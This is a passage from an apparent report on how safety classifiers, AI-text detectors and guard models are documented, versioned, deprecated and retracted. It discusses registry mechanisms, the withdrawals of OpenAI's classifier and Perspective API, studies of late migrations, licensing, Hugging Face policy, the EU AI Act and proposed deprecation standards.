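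A publisher can also archive a whole project to show that it won't receive updates. The Hacker News (2025) reports that PyPI recommends first publishing a final release whose description warns users and names alternatives. If a project looks malicious, PyPI's administrators can quarantine it, which prevents installation.

In August, PyPI (2025) began to include each project's status in the data that installers read. PEP 792, the design behind this change, also defines a "deprecated" status for obsolete projects, but at that point PyPI supported only "active", "archived" and "quarantined".

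| Mechanism | Effect on installation | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| npm deprecation | None | Message in the terminal |
| PyPI yanked release | Installer usually picks another release | May not notice |
| PyPI archived project | None | Project page, or a warning if the installer supports it |
| PyPI quarantined project | Blocked | Installation fails |
| "Deprecated" under PEP 792 | None | A warning, if the registry and the installer both support it |

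Of these, only npm's message reliably gives a publisher's explanation to the person installing the software. PEP 792 says that installers "MAY" warn about a deprecated project, so each installer's developers decide whether to do so. *Announcement*, a post on Python's forum about the August change, mentions requests its author had opened to coordinate such warnings. It also advises people who run private copies of the registry to pass the statuses on, since their users might otherwise never receive them.

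The Python design would need changes before it suited safety tools. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* gives every project one status for all its releases. A guard model may have one bad revision among several good ones, so npm's option to deprecate a single version would fit better. A status also can't indicate that a detector works on research abstracts but not on marketing copy.

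A deprecation message at installation doesn't guarantee that developers will stop using a release. *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (2021) found that 27% of npm packages that use other packages relied directly on at least one deprecated release. Half of these cases involved 40 releases, and the deprecation message for each named a replacement. Some developers may have installed the release before it was deprecated, and others may have used automated systems that printed the message where nobody read it. The figures don't distinguish these developers from those who read the message and ignored it.

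### OpenAI's classifier and Perspective API

A company that hosts its tool can withdraw it far more completely than a publisher of downloadable weights can, because users have no copies. OpenAI's AI-text classifier was available from January 31 to July 20, 2023. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available* reported that visitors to the tool's address found only a "Page Not Found" message. OpenAI explained in a note above its original announcement that it had withdrawn the tool because of its low accuracy.

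A teacher who had bookmarked the classifier would therefore have learned that it was gone but not why. The note also includes no advice about verdicts people had already received, though a student wrongly flagged in March could have used such advice in July.

When OpenAI withdrew its new classifier for being inaccurate, its older one, presumably the GPT-2 detector, could still be downloaded from Hugging Face. In January, OpenAI had described the new classifier as significantly more reliable than the older one on text from recent AI systems. Its note on the withdrawal didn't mention the older detector.

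Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective API over a longer period. It accepted requests for access and for higher usage limits until February 2026 and will run the service until December 31, which gives customers at least ten months to find a replacement. It isn't offering direct migration support, though it mentions in its notice that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

Switching may be difficult for some forums. Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative to Perspective, but it covers only seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. Detoxify was also trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A forum that finds a suitable tool will still have to choose new thresholds.

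Researchers have a different problem. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Leaving aside 18 critiques, they sorted the papers by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

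After the closure, researchers who want to check this work will have only Hartmann and colleagues' published archive of 5.9 million scores covering 77 public datasets. It also contains query details and an identifier for each text, but not the texts themselves. Leaving out the texts complies with the original datasets' licenses and avoids spreading abusive material, but users have to get the texts from the original sources, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

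A researcher can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, or to check a published result that used one of the 77 datasets. The archive can't provide scores for new texts. It also can't provide the scores an earlier version of Perspective would have given, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether a surprising result from 2021 came from the text or from a later retraining.

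Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave to annotators and its remaining data on scores. They argue that this would be little burden to Jigsaw. An owner can also hand a tool over instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. On a hub, an owner can easily transfer a repository to an organization they belong to, but needs Hugging Face's help to transfer it directly to another user. Finding someone willing to maintain an aging classifier is likely to be harder.

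### Projects that rarely remove a model

Publishers' decisions matter only if the projects that use their models respond. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 323 open-source projects that use downloadable models, to see when developers added, removed or replaced a model. They also tracked these changes for ordinary software libraries.

| | Models | Libraries |
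|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with any change | 406 (14.4%) | 1,073 (38.1%) |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measured | 38.9% |

Developers changed their models a little over a third as often as they changed their libraries. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the library figures include version updates, but most models don't have version numbers, so Banyongrakkul and colleagues couldn't count updates to them. A model's behavior can also change without an edit to the project's code. Earlier research they cite found that only 12% of projects pin a revision, and they saw the same pattern in their own data.

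The figures for removals don't have this weakness, and they are more relevant to withdrawn tools. Banyongrakkul and colleagues divided the projects into 451 series of releases. Developers removed at least one model in 8.2% of the series and at least one library in 35.5%. In series where the number of models grew, it typically doubled after the project first adopted one. Developers never removed or replaced anything in 41% of these series.

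Projects also seldom documented removals, and only 17% of removals left any trace in release notes, code comments or similar records. The researchers found a stated reason for 328 changes of all kinds, 12 of which involved a model's deprecation or the end of a feature that used it. If a project dropped a toxicity classifier because of a retraction, other users of the classifier would probably not find out from the project's records.

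An old model's name in a project's code doesn't prove that the product still uses it. In the study, about a third of the changes with a stated reason were for testing or evaluating models. A publisher that searched public code for projects that depend on a faulty detector would therefore find some that had never shown its verdicts to users. The study covers all types of model and has no results specific to safety tools.

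### Late repairs after a hosted model shuts down

Developers can't put off replacing a hosted model indefinitely, because the provider eventually shuts it down. In *When the Model Retires* (September 2026), Kim studied how developers responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired language models and related services. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved a project off a retired model, then compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. Two researchers checked 300 of the changes by hand and found that only 62% were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the main results for the errors.

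An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Popular projects were no quicker to migrate than obscure ones. The hand-checked sample only partly supports Kim's description of the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. Among genuine migrations after a shutdown, 40% were repairs to a product in use, 45% were planned changes that didn't mention a failure, and 14% were cleanup. Clear repairs therefore made up about a third of all migrations, although some developers may have fixed a failure without mentioning it.

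The repairs were often slow. Of the changes made after a shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

Longer notice seems to help, but not consistently:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Share of changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
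| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by about 61% (the odds are proportional to the notice period raised to the power of −1.36). But across the 13 retirements, the correlation is only moderate (−0.53, p = 0.06), and the Assistants API is an outlier. Moving off it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Six months' notice didn't guarantee that developers migrated on time.

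In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the product's code hid the failure by turning the error into something that looked like a normal result. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A comment filter written in the same way might return "not toxic" for every comment, and its moderators would see no flagged comments.

In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into the code. In about 93%, they simply replaced the old name with the new one, and only 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything. Changing only the name may be acceptable for an app that drafts emails, but a moderation team that did so would be applying its old threshold to a new classifier's scores.

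Kim could observe only projects whose developers recorded a migration, so abandoned products that still call a discontinued service are missing from the study. The study also covers language models in general rather than moderation services. Even so, it suggests what Perspective's customers may face in January. Many developers responded late even when the service was about to stop working. That is discouraging for downloaded tools, because a retracted classifier on a company's own server will keep working indefinitely and nothing forces the company to respond.

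Several developers in Kim's sample learned of the retirement from an error message. Emails had gone to the person who created the account, sometimes a contractor. Kim recommends that providers put a deprecation warning in the service's own responses so that it reaches the running product.

### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

Datasets are a closer comparison for downloadable models, because publishers can't recall downloaded copies of either. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, review earlier research on retractions and find no standard process. In a case study of six prominent datasets, the publishers of three gave no reason for removing them. Two of these were collections of people's images, MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC. Announcements about retracted datasets were scattered across news articles, conference papers and researchers'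 own websites.

Researchers kept using some datasets after they were retracted, including in peer-reviewed papers. Some may have decided to ignore the retraction, but others probably had an old copy or downloaded one from another site, and saw no sign that anything was wrong. Longjohn and colleagues don't report how many researchers were in each group.

The retraction of Tiny Images was much easier to find. Its creators withdrew the dataset, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the internet, because it contained offensive content. Its page on Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data, stayed up with the reason for the retraction and the notice "This dataset has been retracted and should not be used". Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories keep a permanent page of this kind, with a standardized report, at the address where people used to find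 the data.

A corrected replacement doesn't solve the problem by itself. The documentation for a popular dataset on German bank customers mislabeled the categories of eight variables. For example, customers who rented their homes appeared to own them. A researcher donated a corrected version under a new name in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues note that the original, from 1994, has been widely used in machine-learning research.

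This evidence supports using clear notices but doesn't measure how well they work, because Longjohn and colleagues don't compare later use of Tiny Images with later use of datasets that disappeared without explanation.

### Deleting a tool or leaving it up with a warning

Deletion protects new users who would never have read a warning. That is reason enough to delete malware, such as the fake Privacy Filter. Nobody benefits from keeping the files public, and a few security researchers can study them privately.

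Most faulty safety tools are different because they still do part of their job. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 abusive comments a day. Its classifier misses 400 of them, and a better one would miss 100. The publisher deletes the faulty classifier, the forum's server restarts and can't download it, and the forum's code lets everything through. If the forum takes 39 days to install the better classifier, as long as the median delay in Kim's study, the results are as follows:

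| | Abusive comments missed per day | Difference from keeping the old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 39, no classifier | 1,000 | 600 more |
| From day 40, better classifier | 100 | 300 fewer |

By day 39, the forum has missed 23,400 more abusive comments than it would have with the faulty classifier. The better classifier takes another 78 days to make up for them. Deletion therefore works better than an unread notice, but only after about four months. If a notice would have led the forum to make the same change within 39 days, deletion only does harm.

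A publisher has a good argument for quickly removing a tool whose main fault is false alarms. When a detector of AI-written text stops working, it also stops producing false accusations, and a school can go back to judging essays as it did before. For this reason, OpenAI's abrupt closure of its classifier probably did little damage. Publishers should be more hesitant to remove a threat filter because of low recall.

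Researchers are usually better off if the files stay available, since someone who labeled a million comments with a classifier may need to rerun it to find out which conclusions the fault affected.

Publishers on a hub can limit automatic use of a model while keeping it available to researchers. Gating the model stops anonymous automatic downloads, but researchers can still request the files. A publisher could also delete the weights from "main" and leave them in the repository's history, which would work somewhat like yanking a release on PyPI. Code that loads the latest version would fail, but a researcher could still load the old revision by specifying its hash.

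Both methods can break an unpinned safeguard at its next restart, so the publisher should announce a date well in advance and put the warning where running systems will receive it. Hosts can include it in their responses. A publisher of downloadable weights can't reach running systems this way unless the loading library checks for a notice, and the Transformers code described earlier doesn't request the card. Deployers can partly protect themselves by deciding what their product does when the filter is missing and testing that behavior. For example, they can disconnect the filter on a test server, send a threatening message, and see whether it gets through.

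## Licenses, hub rules and law behind the labels

A publisher who writes an honest model card or retracts a faulty classifier usually does so voluntarily. The model's license, the hub's terms and the law could all require publishers to be accurate, or developers to heed warnings and retractions, but each requires less than a user might expect.

### Why "research only" rarely binds anyone

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded foundation models and found an explicit license for 425. The license was permissive for 307 models (61.4% of the 500), most often Apache 2.0 (223) or MIT (63). Permissive licenses let anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notices.

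Suppose a student uploads a toxicity classifier under Apache 2.0 and writes "for research only, not for production" on its card. A company that wants to sell a moderation product could reason as follows:

1. The license gives everyone the right to use the model and doesn't limit the purpose.
2. The license sets conditions for passing the model on, such as keeping notices. Chae and colleagues treat this list of conditions as complete, and "research only" isn't on it.
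3. The card isn't a contract. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), licenses don't generally refer to model cards, so a use that a card calls out of scope isn't prohibited in the way that a use policy can prohibit it.
4. The company therefore already has permission, and the sentence on the card is only advice.

A court might still read the card and the license together. Chae and colleagues conclude that a permissive license often overrides such restrictions, but not always, so the student might still win. The warning may also be used as evidence, just as the students' test results were used against Workado.

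Permissive licenses usually disclaim warranties and limit the publisher's liability, so if the classifier lets threats through, the company will find it hard to recover its losses from the student. That seems fair for a free tool, but the company takes on the risk of errors that the student may never have measured.

The student can't solve the problem by writing "research only" into the license and still calling the classifier open source. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which Apache 2.0 and MIT meet. The definition doesn't allow licenses to discriminate against fields of endeavor, so a license that excludes commercial moderation would not qualify.

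### Acceptable use policies

Some publishers add an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden or restricted uses. Chae and colleagues found a reference to one on the cards of 106 models (21.2%). For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom license, as with Meta's Llama models. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

The count leaves out 96 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has a usage policy, but no document in those models' repositories mentions it, including the cards and licenses. With these models included, the share would have been 40.4%.

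Even linking to extra restrictions may not be enough to bind users. A permissive license grants permission without needing the user's agreement, but extra restrictions generally bind users only if they agreed to them or had fair notice. US courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), one of the cases that Chae and colleagues cite, an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked on a bookseller's web pages.

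A developer who loads a guard model through code may get even less notice than that customer did. Publishers have a stronger case if they gate the model and require users to accept the policy before downloading.

But most of these policies wouldn't address unreliability even if they were binding. Chae and colleagues compare the policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five restrict harmful, unlawful and deceptive uses, and some add categories such as military or medical uses. None lists using a tool on data unlike its training data as a restricted use. A forum that ran an English toxicity classifier on Hindi comments would probably not violate any of them. Meta's policy for Llama 4 comes closest to addressing unreliability because it treats a failure to disclose as a violation that can end the license. A company that hid a guard model's known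 faults from customers might fall under that rule.

Critics of use restrictions argue that publishers can't enforce them. Users are spread across many countries, violations are hard to detect, and a lawsuit costs more than most small publishers can pay. Copyright may not protect the weights, because it requires a human author. No court has settled the question, but if weights aren't protected, a copyright license gives the publisher little to enforce. Critics also worry that restrictions will make researchers cautious about legitimate work.

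Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult but argue that policies can still shape what people consider acceptable, and that a hub can make users acknowledge safety information before downloading or delist models linked to repeated misuse. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that attaches a use policy and replaces the copyright notice with the model card. Under such a license, a catalog that copied a detector would presumably have to keep its card, just as it now has to keep the copyright notice.

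For safety tools, a duty to pass on the error rates looks more useful than a ban on production use. A ban would also cover a small forum whose only alternative is no filter. If the forum received the error rates instead, it could make its own choice with better information.

### What Hugging Face requires, recommends and removes

Hugging Face recommends a model card with limitations and test results but doesn't require one. It says publishers "can" specify a license, either by choosing a standard one or by linking to their own.

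Publishers must accept Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), which forbid misleading content. The company can remove anything it has a concern about, at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, recorded no change to the terms between May and October 2026 (*Hugging Face Terms of Service*).

Hugging Face sets out what it acts against in a separate content policy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy's bans on malware and on rewarding people for likes. The fake Privacy Filter clearly broke the malware ban. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the policy also covers fraudulent and intentionally deceptive content.

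| What a publisher does | Hugging Face's position |
|---|---|
| Uploads a model with no card | Allowed |
| Leaves out limitations or error rates | Allowed, against its recommendation |
| Uploads malware | Banned, with immediate action |
| Invents an accuracy figure | Banned as misleading, and probably as intentionally deceptive |
| Publishes a wrong figure by mistake | Arguably misleading; removal is at the company's discretion |
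| Leaves an outdated figure in place | Unclear |

Inaccurate performance claims can therefore be grounds for removal, but Hugging Face doesn't define when a claim becomes misleading. For example, Desklib's statement that its detector "currently leads" a benchmark may have been true when Desklib wrote it, but nobody has to check it again.

GitHub's more specific rule, *Misinformation and Disinformation*, bans inaccurate content that is likely to harm the public, even if the inaccuracy is unintentional. It gives unsupported medical claims as an example. A false claim about a self-harm detector might fall under that rule, but an exaggerated score for a spam filter probably wouldn't.

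Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository. The form offers four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or other. A classifier that misses half of all threats fits "not working" best, even though it runs without errors. Hugging Face promises that its moderators will review reported comments, but for reported repositories it describes only the opening of a public discussion. That discussion could warn other users who visit the page.

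In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face says it wants users and repository owners to resolve conflicts together and will intervene only when necessary. Its staff have also written cards for the most-downloaded models, including their biases and out-of-scope uses, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

Besides removing content, Hugging Face can "unrank" it, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). This could be the better choice for a faulty safety tool, since fewer new users would find it and products that already load it would keep running.

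Users download tools at their own risk. Hugging Face disclaims any guarantee that models are accurate or reliable, and it generally caps its liability for free services at $50. It has models scanned for malicious code, but the scans don't measure how often a classifier is wrong. *Hugging Face*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that users can see the scan results before downloading.

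### Component suppliers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III and safety components of certain regulated products. One listed use is detecting prohibited behavior by students during tests, so a detector of AI-written exam answers might count as high-risk. An ordinary forum's toxicity filter probably wouldn't.

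Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. The Act covers providers wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of these rules in July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028, for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

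Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of such a system will need a written agreement with any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement will have to cover the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, a firm that buys an AI-text detector to build into its exam-monitoring software could use this requirement to demand the detector's false positive rates for students who write in a second language.

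The rule exempts anyone who offers a component to the public under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the firm instead downloads a detector from a hub under Apache 2.0, the publisher has no obligations to the firm under this rule. The firm's own obligations stay the same, so it has to find any information missing from the model card itself.

A small toxicity classifier is clearly not a general-purpose model, but a guard model built on a chatbot, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, might be one because it may keep some of the chatbot's general abilities. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on those models. Chae and colleagues explain that free and open-source models are also exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵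 operations.

Recital 89 of the Act's original text only recommends that publishers of free components follow common documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets. Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties, so a publisher can ignore this one without penalty.

The exception also gives publishers an odd incentive to avoid research-only licenses. A license that restricts use to research probably doesn't count as free and open-source, so a publisher who chooses one may lose the exception. A publisher who chooses Apache 2.0 keeps it, even if they write nothing about failures.

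### When a user becomes the provider

*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A school network that turned a general writing checker into an exam-cheating detector could take on those duties.

Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, where relevant to compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to disclose a safety tool's errors to the next company in the chain.

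A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence such as "not for high-risk use" does little to restrain users under a permissive license, but it relieves the provider of having to explain how the system fails. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems that their publishers don't offer for high-risk uses, so many uploaders wouldn't have this duty anyway.

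### Filters as legal safeguards

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Most of what this reference calls safety tools won't qualify. For example, a guard model that keeps a shopping chatbot polite isn't intended to reduce such risks, though one that stops a talking toy from giving children dangerous instructions might be.

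A different part of the amendment already affects filters. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters can count as safeguards. In its explanation of the ban, the European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output in the specific case, including when users try to bypass them.

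The provider of an image generator would struggle to meet this standard by citing an F1 score from a guard model's card. The provider would need to test the guard with its own generator, on prompts written to evade the guard. The standard is a much stronger reason to measure a downloaded filter's misses than anything in a permissive license or Hugging Face's terms.

### California's law on frontier developers

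California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't cover small classifiers. Its requirement to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, a classifier with 110 million parameters, such as MetaHateBERT, would need about 150 quadrillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Even a guard model with 12 billion parameters would need about 1.4 quadrillion. Chae and colleagues note that only a few closed models are known or projected to exceed the threshold.

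A large company that is covered because of its biggest model may also publish a small detector. Its protocol would still be about catastrophic risks and wouldn't have to include the detector's false positive rate. Other state laws with a similar threshold wouldn't cover these tools either. Consumer protection law has no such threshold, so the FTC could act against Workado over a student project.

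### Who has to test

These rules sometimes require testing, mainly by the company that builds a tool into a product. An EU provider of a high-risk system has to show that the whole system complies, and an American seller needs evidence for its advertising claims. A volunteer moderator who installs a free classifier on a forum may have no legal duty to test it.

There are good reasons to put most of the burden on whoever deploys the tool. Only they know which comments it will classify, what threshold it uses and what happens to flagged users. Students who were liable for every use of their free classifiers would probably stop publishing them.

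But a publisher can run a test once for thousands of users, and it knows which data went into training. A small forum may have no labeled comments to test on and no one to label them. If publishers leave all testing to deployers, many will repeat the same work and others will skip it.

Hugging Face is poorly placed to do the testing itself. A malware scan can look for the same dangerous code in every upload, but testing a toxicity classifier requires labeled comments and a decision about what counts as toxic. The company could more easily check whether a model card gives an error rate, a threshold and a test set.

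The most reasonable division of responsibility would be for publishers to report truthfully what they did and didn't test, and for deployers to test the tool on their own data before relying on it. Current rules support the deployers' part better than the publishers'. A publisher risks removal from the hub for inventing an error rate, but usually breaks no rule by leaving a bad measured rate off the card of a free classifier.

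## Proposed standards for documentation, versioning and retraction

Few rules require publishers to state a free classifier's error rates or explain why they withdrew it, so improvement depends mostly on standards that publishers and hubs choose to adopt. Researchers have proposed several such standards, mostly for datasets, benchmarks or large language models, and some parts suit safety tools better than others.

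### Reports on withdrawn datasets

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six image and video datasets whose creators had withdrawn them or removed part of their contents. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, in April 2019. Within two months somebody had uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers used it hundreds of times in later papers.

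Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report with six parts. They illustrate it with an invented case in which a lab collected six million faces for FaceFeels, a dataset for training emotion detectors.

| Part of the report | What the creators explain | FaceFeels example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why they are withdrawing the data, and who is at risk | No consent from the people pictured; doubtful science |
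| Execution and mitigation | How access will end, and whom they will tell | The lab emails everyone who applied for the data and asks another site to delete its copy |
| Appeal | How users can object | 30 days to object, and an answer within 15 |
| Timeline | When each step happens | Removal 30 days after the announcement |
| Later access | Who may still use the data | Researchers doing audits or fairness studies |
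| Publication check | What authors must confirm to conferences | Authors with permission attach the approved terms |

Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier such as a DOI. A major conference or professional body would run a central register of withdrawn datasets, where anyone could look up a dataset or report a problem with it. DOIs were rare when Luccioni and colleagues wrote. In one study they cite, about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one.

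The plan's user emails and publication check work less well for safety tools. The FaceFeels lab can email its users because it kept a list of applicants, but the publisher of an ungated classifier has no such list. The publication check covers researchers but misses companies that build a classifier into a product, because they don't submit the product to a conference. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that industrial uses of a dataset may leave no citations for outsiders to find.

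The mitigation plan matters more for a safety tool than for a dataset, because a forum that switches off its only filter may let every threat through, while a researcher who stops using a dataset loses some work. The report therefore has to include instructions on what to run in the meantime.

Luccioni and colleagues allow creators to give less detail when a full explanation could expose them to lawsuits. Companies probably wouldn't take part without this allowance. For a safety tool, though, a publisher could leave out the legal history and still give the corrected error rate, which deployers need. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that if a company publicly promises to follow the framework, the FTC can generally hold it to that promise.

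### Benchmarks and third-party lists

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, adapted the dataset framework to benchmarks and added a way for outsiders to start the process. They list seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

- models already score close to the maximum
- test questions have leaked into training data
- the classes are badly balanced
- too many of the labels are wrong
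- the task no longer matters
- the benchmark rests on assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels have changed their meaning.

Several of these apply directly to safety tools. Few people now need OpenAI's detector of GPT-2 text, and abusive slang changes while a toxicity classifier's training data stays the same. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits, and a single limit would be hard to choose because a filter that misses 30% of attacks might be acceptable as the first of three but not as the only one.

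The process has three steps. First, the benchmark's developers or an outside body regularly assess it against the list of reasons. They then publish a report that explains the decision, names an alternative and tells readers how to treat old results. Finally, they notify users, preferably through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and contact the most important users directly.

Deprecation can also be partial. San Joaquin and colleagues give a hypothetical report on real flaws in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of the tasks they checked because of vague instructions, unfair tests or other problems. Under the sample report, users have six months to switch to a cleaned-up version, and old scores are no longer valid for comparison. A publisher could similarly deprecate an AI-text detector for marketing copy but keep recommending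 it for research abstracts.

Benchmarks are easier to replace than training data because researchers can run the new test on existing models. A safety tool falls in between, because its users don't have to retrain anything but do have to choose a new threshold.

Many hub repositories belong to students who have graduated or companies that have moved on to other work, so nobody may be left to write a report. San Joaquin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a university group runs out of money and doesn't answer a safety institute's request to deprecate its benchmark. After a set waiting period, the institute writes the report itself and adds the benchmark to its public list. In an urgent case, the institute could list the benchmark before notifying the developers.

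It is unclear who should be allowed to declare somebody else's tool unreliable. Companies that sell guard models also publish tests of their competitors' models, and a competitor's list of "unreliable" tools would deserve suspicion even if every test in it were sound. San Joaquin and colleagues want the bodies that keep lists to give verifiable reasons for every entry and let developers appeal, and they suggest a review board of independent experts. An appeal needs at least a contact person, a deadline and the option of a partial deprecation.

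Some disputes would remain because people disagree about what a tool should flag. A classifier that passes crude jokes may be faulty under one forum's rules and correct under another's. A hub could avoid ruling on such cases by publishing outside testers' measurements rather than their opinions on whether the tool is faulty. For example, a tester might report that a given revision missed 41 of 100 threats in a named dataset at a threshold of 0.5. Anyone could repeat the test, the publisher could reply underneath, and each forum could decide whether the 41 misses matter to it. Hub staff would still need to remove malware and fabricated results themselves.

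### Requirements for tools still in use

A retraction comes after the harm has started. Hartmann and colleagues used the history of Perspective API to propose ten requirements for whatever replaces it, and most of them apply from the day of release.

| Requirement | What a publisher or maintainer would do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a citable identifier; record the model, data and metric behind each result |
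| Validity | State what the tool measures, and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Let the tool take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how far people agree about a text |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labeling instructions to outside audit |
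| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the people it affects, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish the results of regular audits and the changes that followed |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding, so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

Specific failures prompted these proposals. Perspective, for example, scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's published documentation didn't mention the limit. Research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

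Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirement. Models on a hub have an advantage because every revision already has a hash that researchers can cite, but their publishers usually don't state where the tool stops working. The contextuality requirement also has a drawback, because a classifier that considers who is speaking to whom needs more personal data about both people.

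If the tests already exist, a student could meet the requirements on reproducibility, validity and languages in an afternoon. Almost no individual could conduct regular audits, consult affected groups and secure long-term funding. Hartmann and colleagues ask three academic associations to set up a permanent working group for this purpose but haven't estimated its cost.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight foundation models. It covers the model's intended and discouraged uses, the models and data that influenced it, its safety training, its behavior in tests, its known failures and untested areas. It also gives the next review date and a contact for safety concerns. Each card applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model may refer to the original card but may not copy it verbatim, and must rerun the safety tests after significant changes.

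The section on influences would be useful for guard models. Developers often train one classifier on labels from another, and a deployer who runs both may think they are independent checks when they miss the same content. But Chae and colleagues treat this history as more important than test scores, which they make optional. For a filter, test scores should come first, because a deployer can use a detector with an unknown history if its error rates are good on local data, but can do little with a detailed history and no error rates. The template also has no entry for a threshold or a false positive rate.

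The template that Chae and colleagues propose is also too long. It has more than 100 checkboxes, many of which concern training methods that a small toxicity classifier never went through. Chae and colleagues themselves say that a template should avoid flooding developers with items. They also cite legal research which found that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, but some people who install such classifiers are volunteer moderators, who may lack technical skill.

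If a hub made the full card compulsory, students would probably either stop uploading classifiers or fill the boxes with meaningless text. Most risk sections on Hugging Face already contain only the template's placeholder. A lighter rule would require publishers to enter an error rate or select "not tested" for a handful of items, such as false positives, misses and each language they list. Selecting "not tested" takes a few seconds, and a deployer would learn more from it than from an empty section.

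Publishers could still report only their best results. To address this, Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, checks by the hub and community benchmarks. A hub's software can check that a publisher who reports recall also reports the false positive rate and threshold, though the hub can't easily check whether reported error rates are accurate.

### Flaw reports from users

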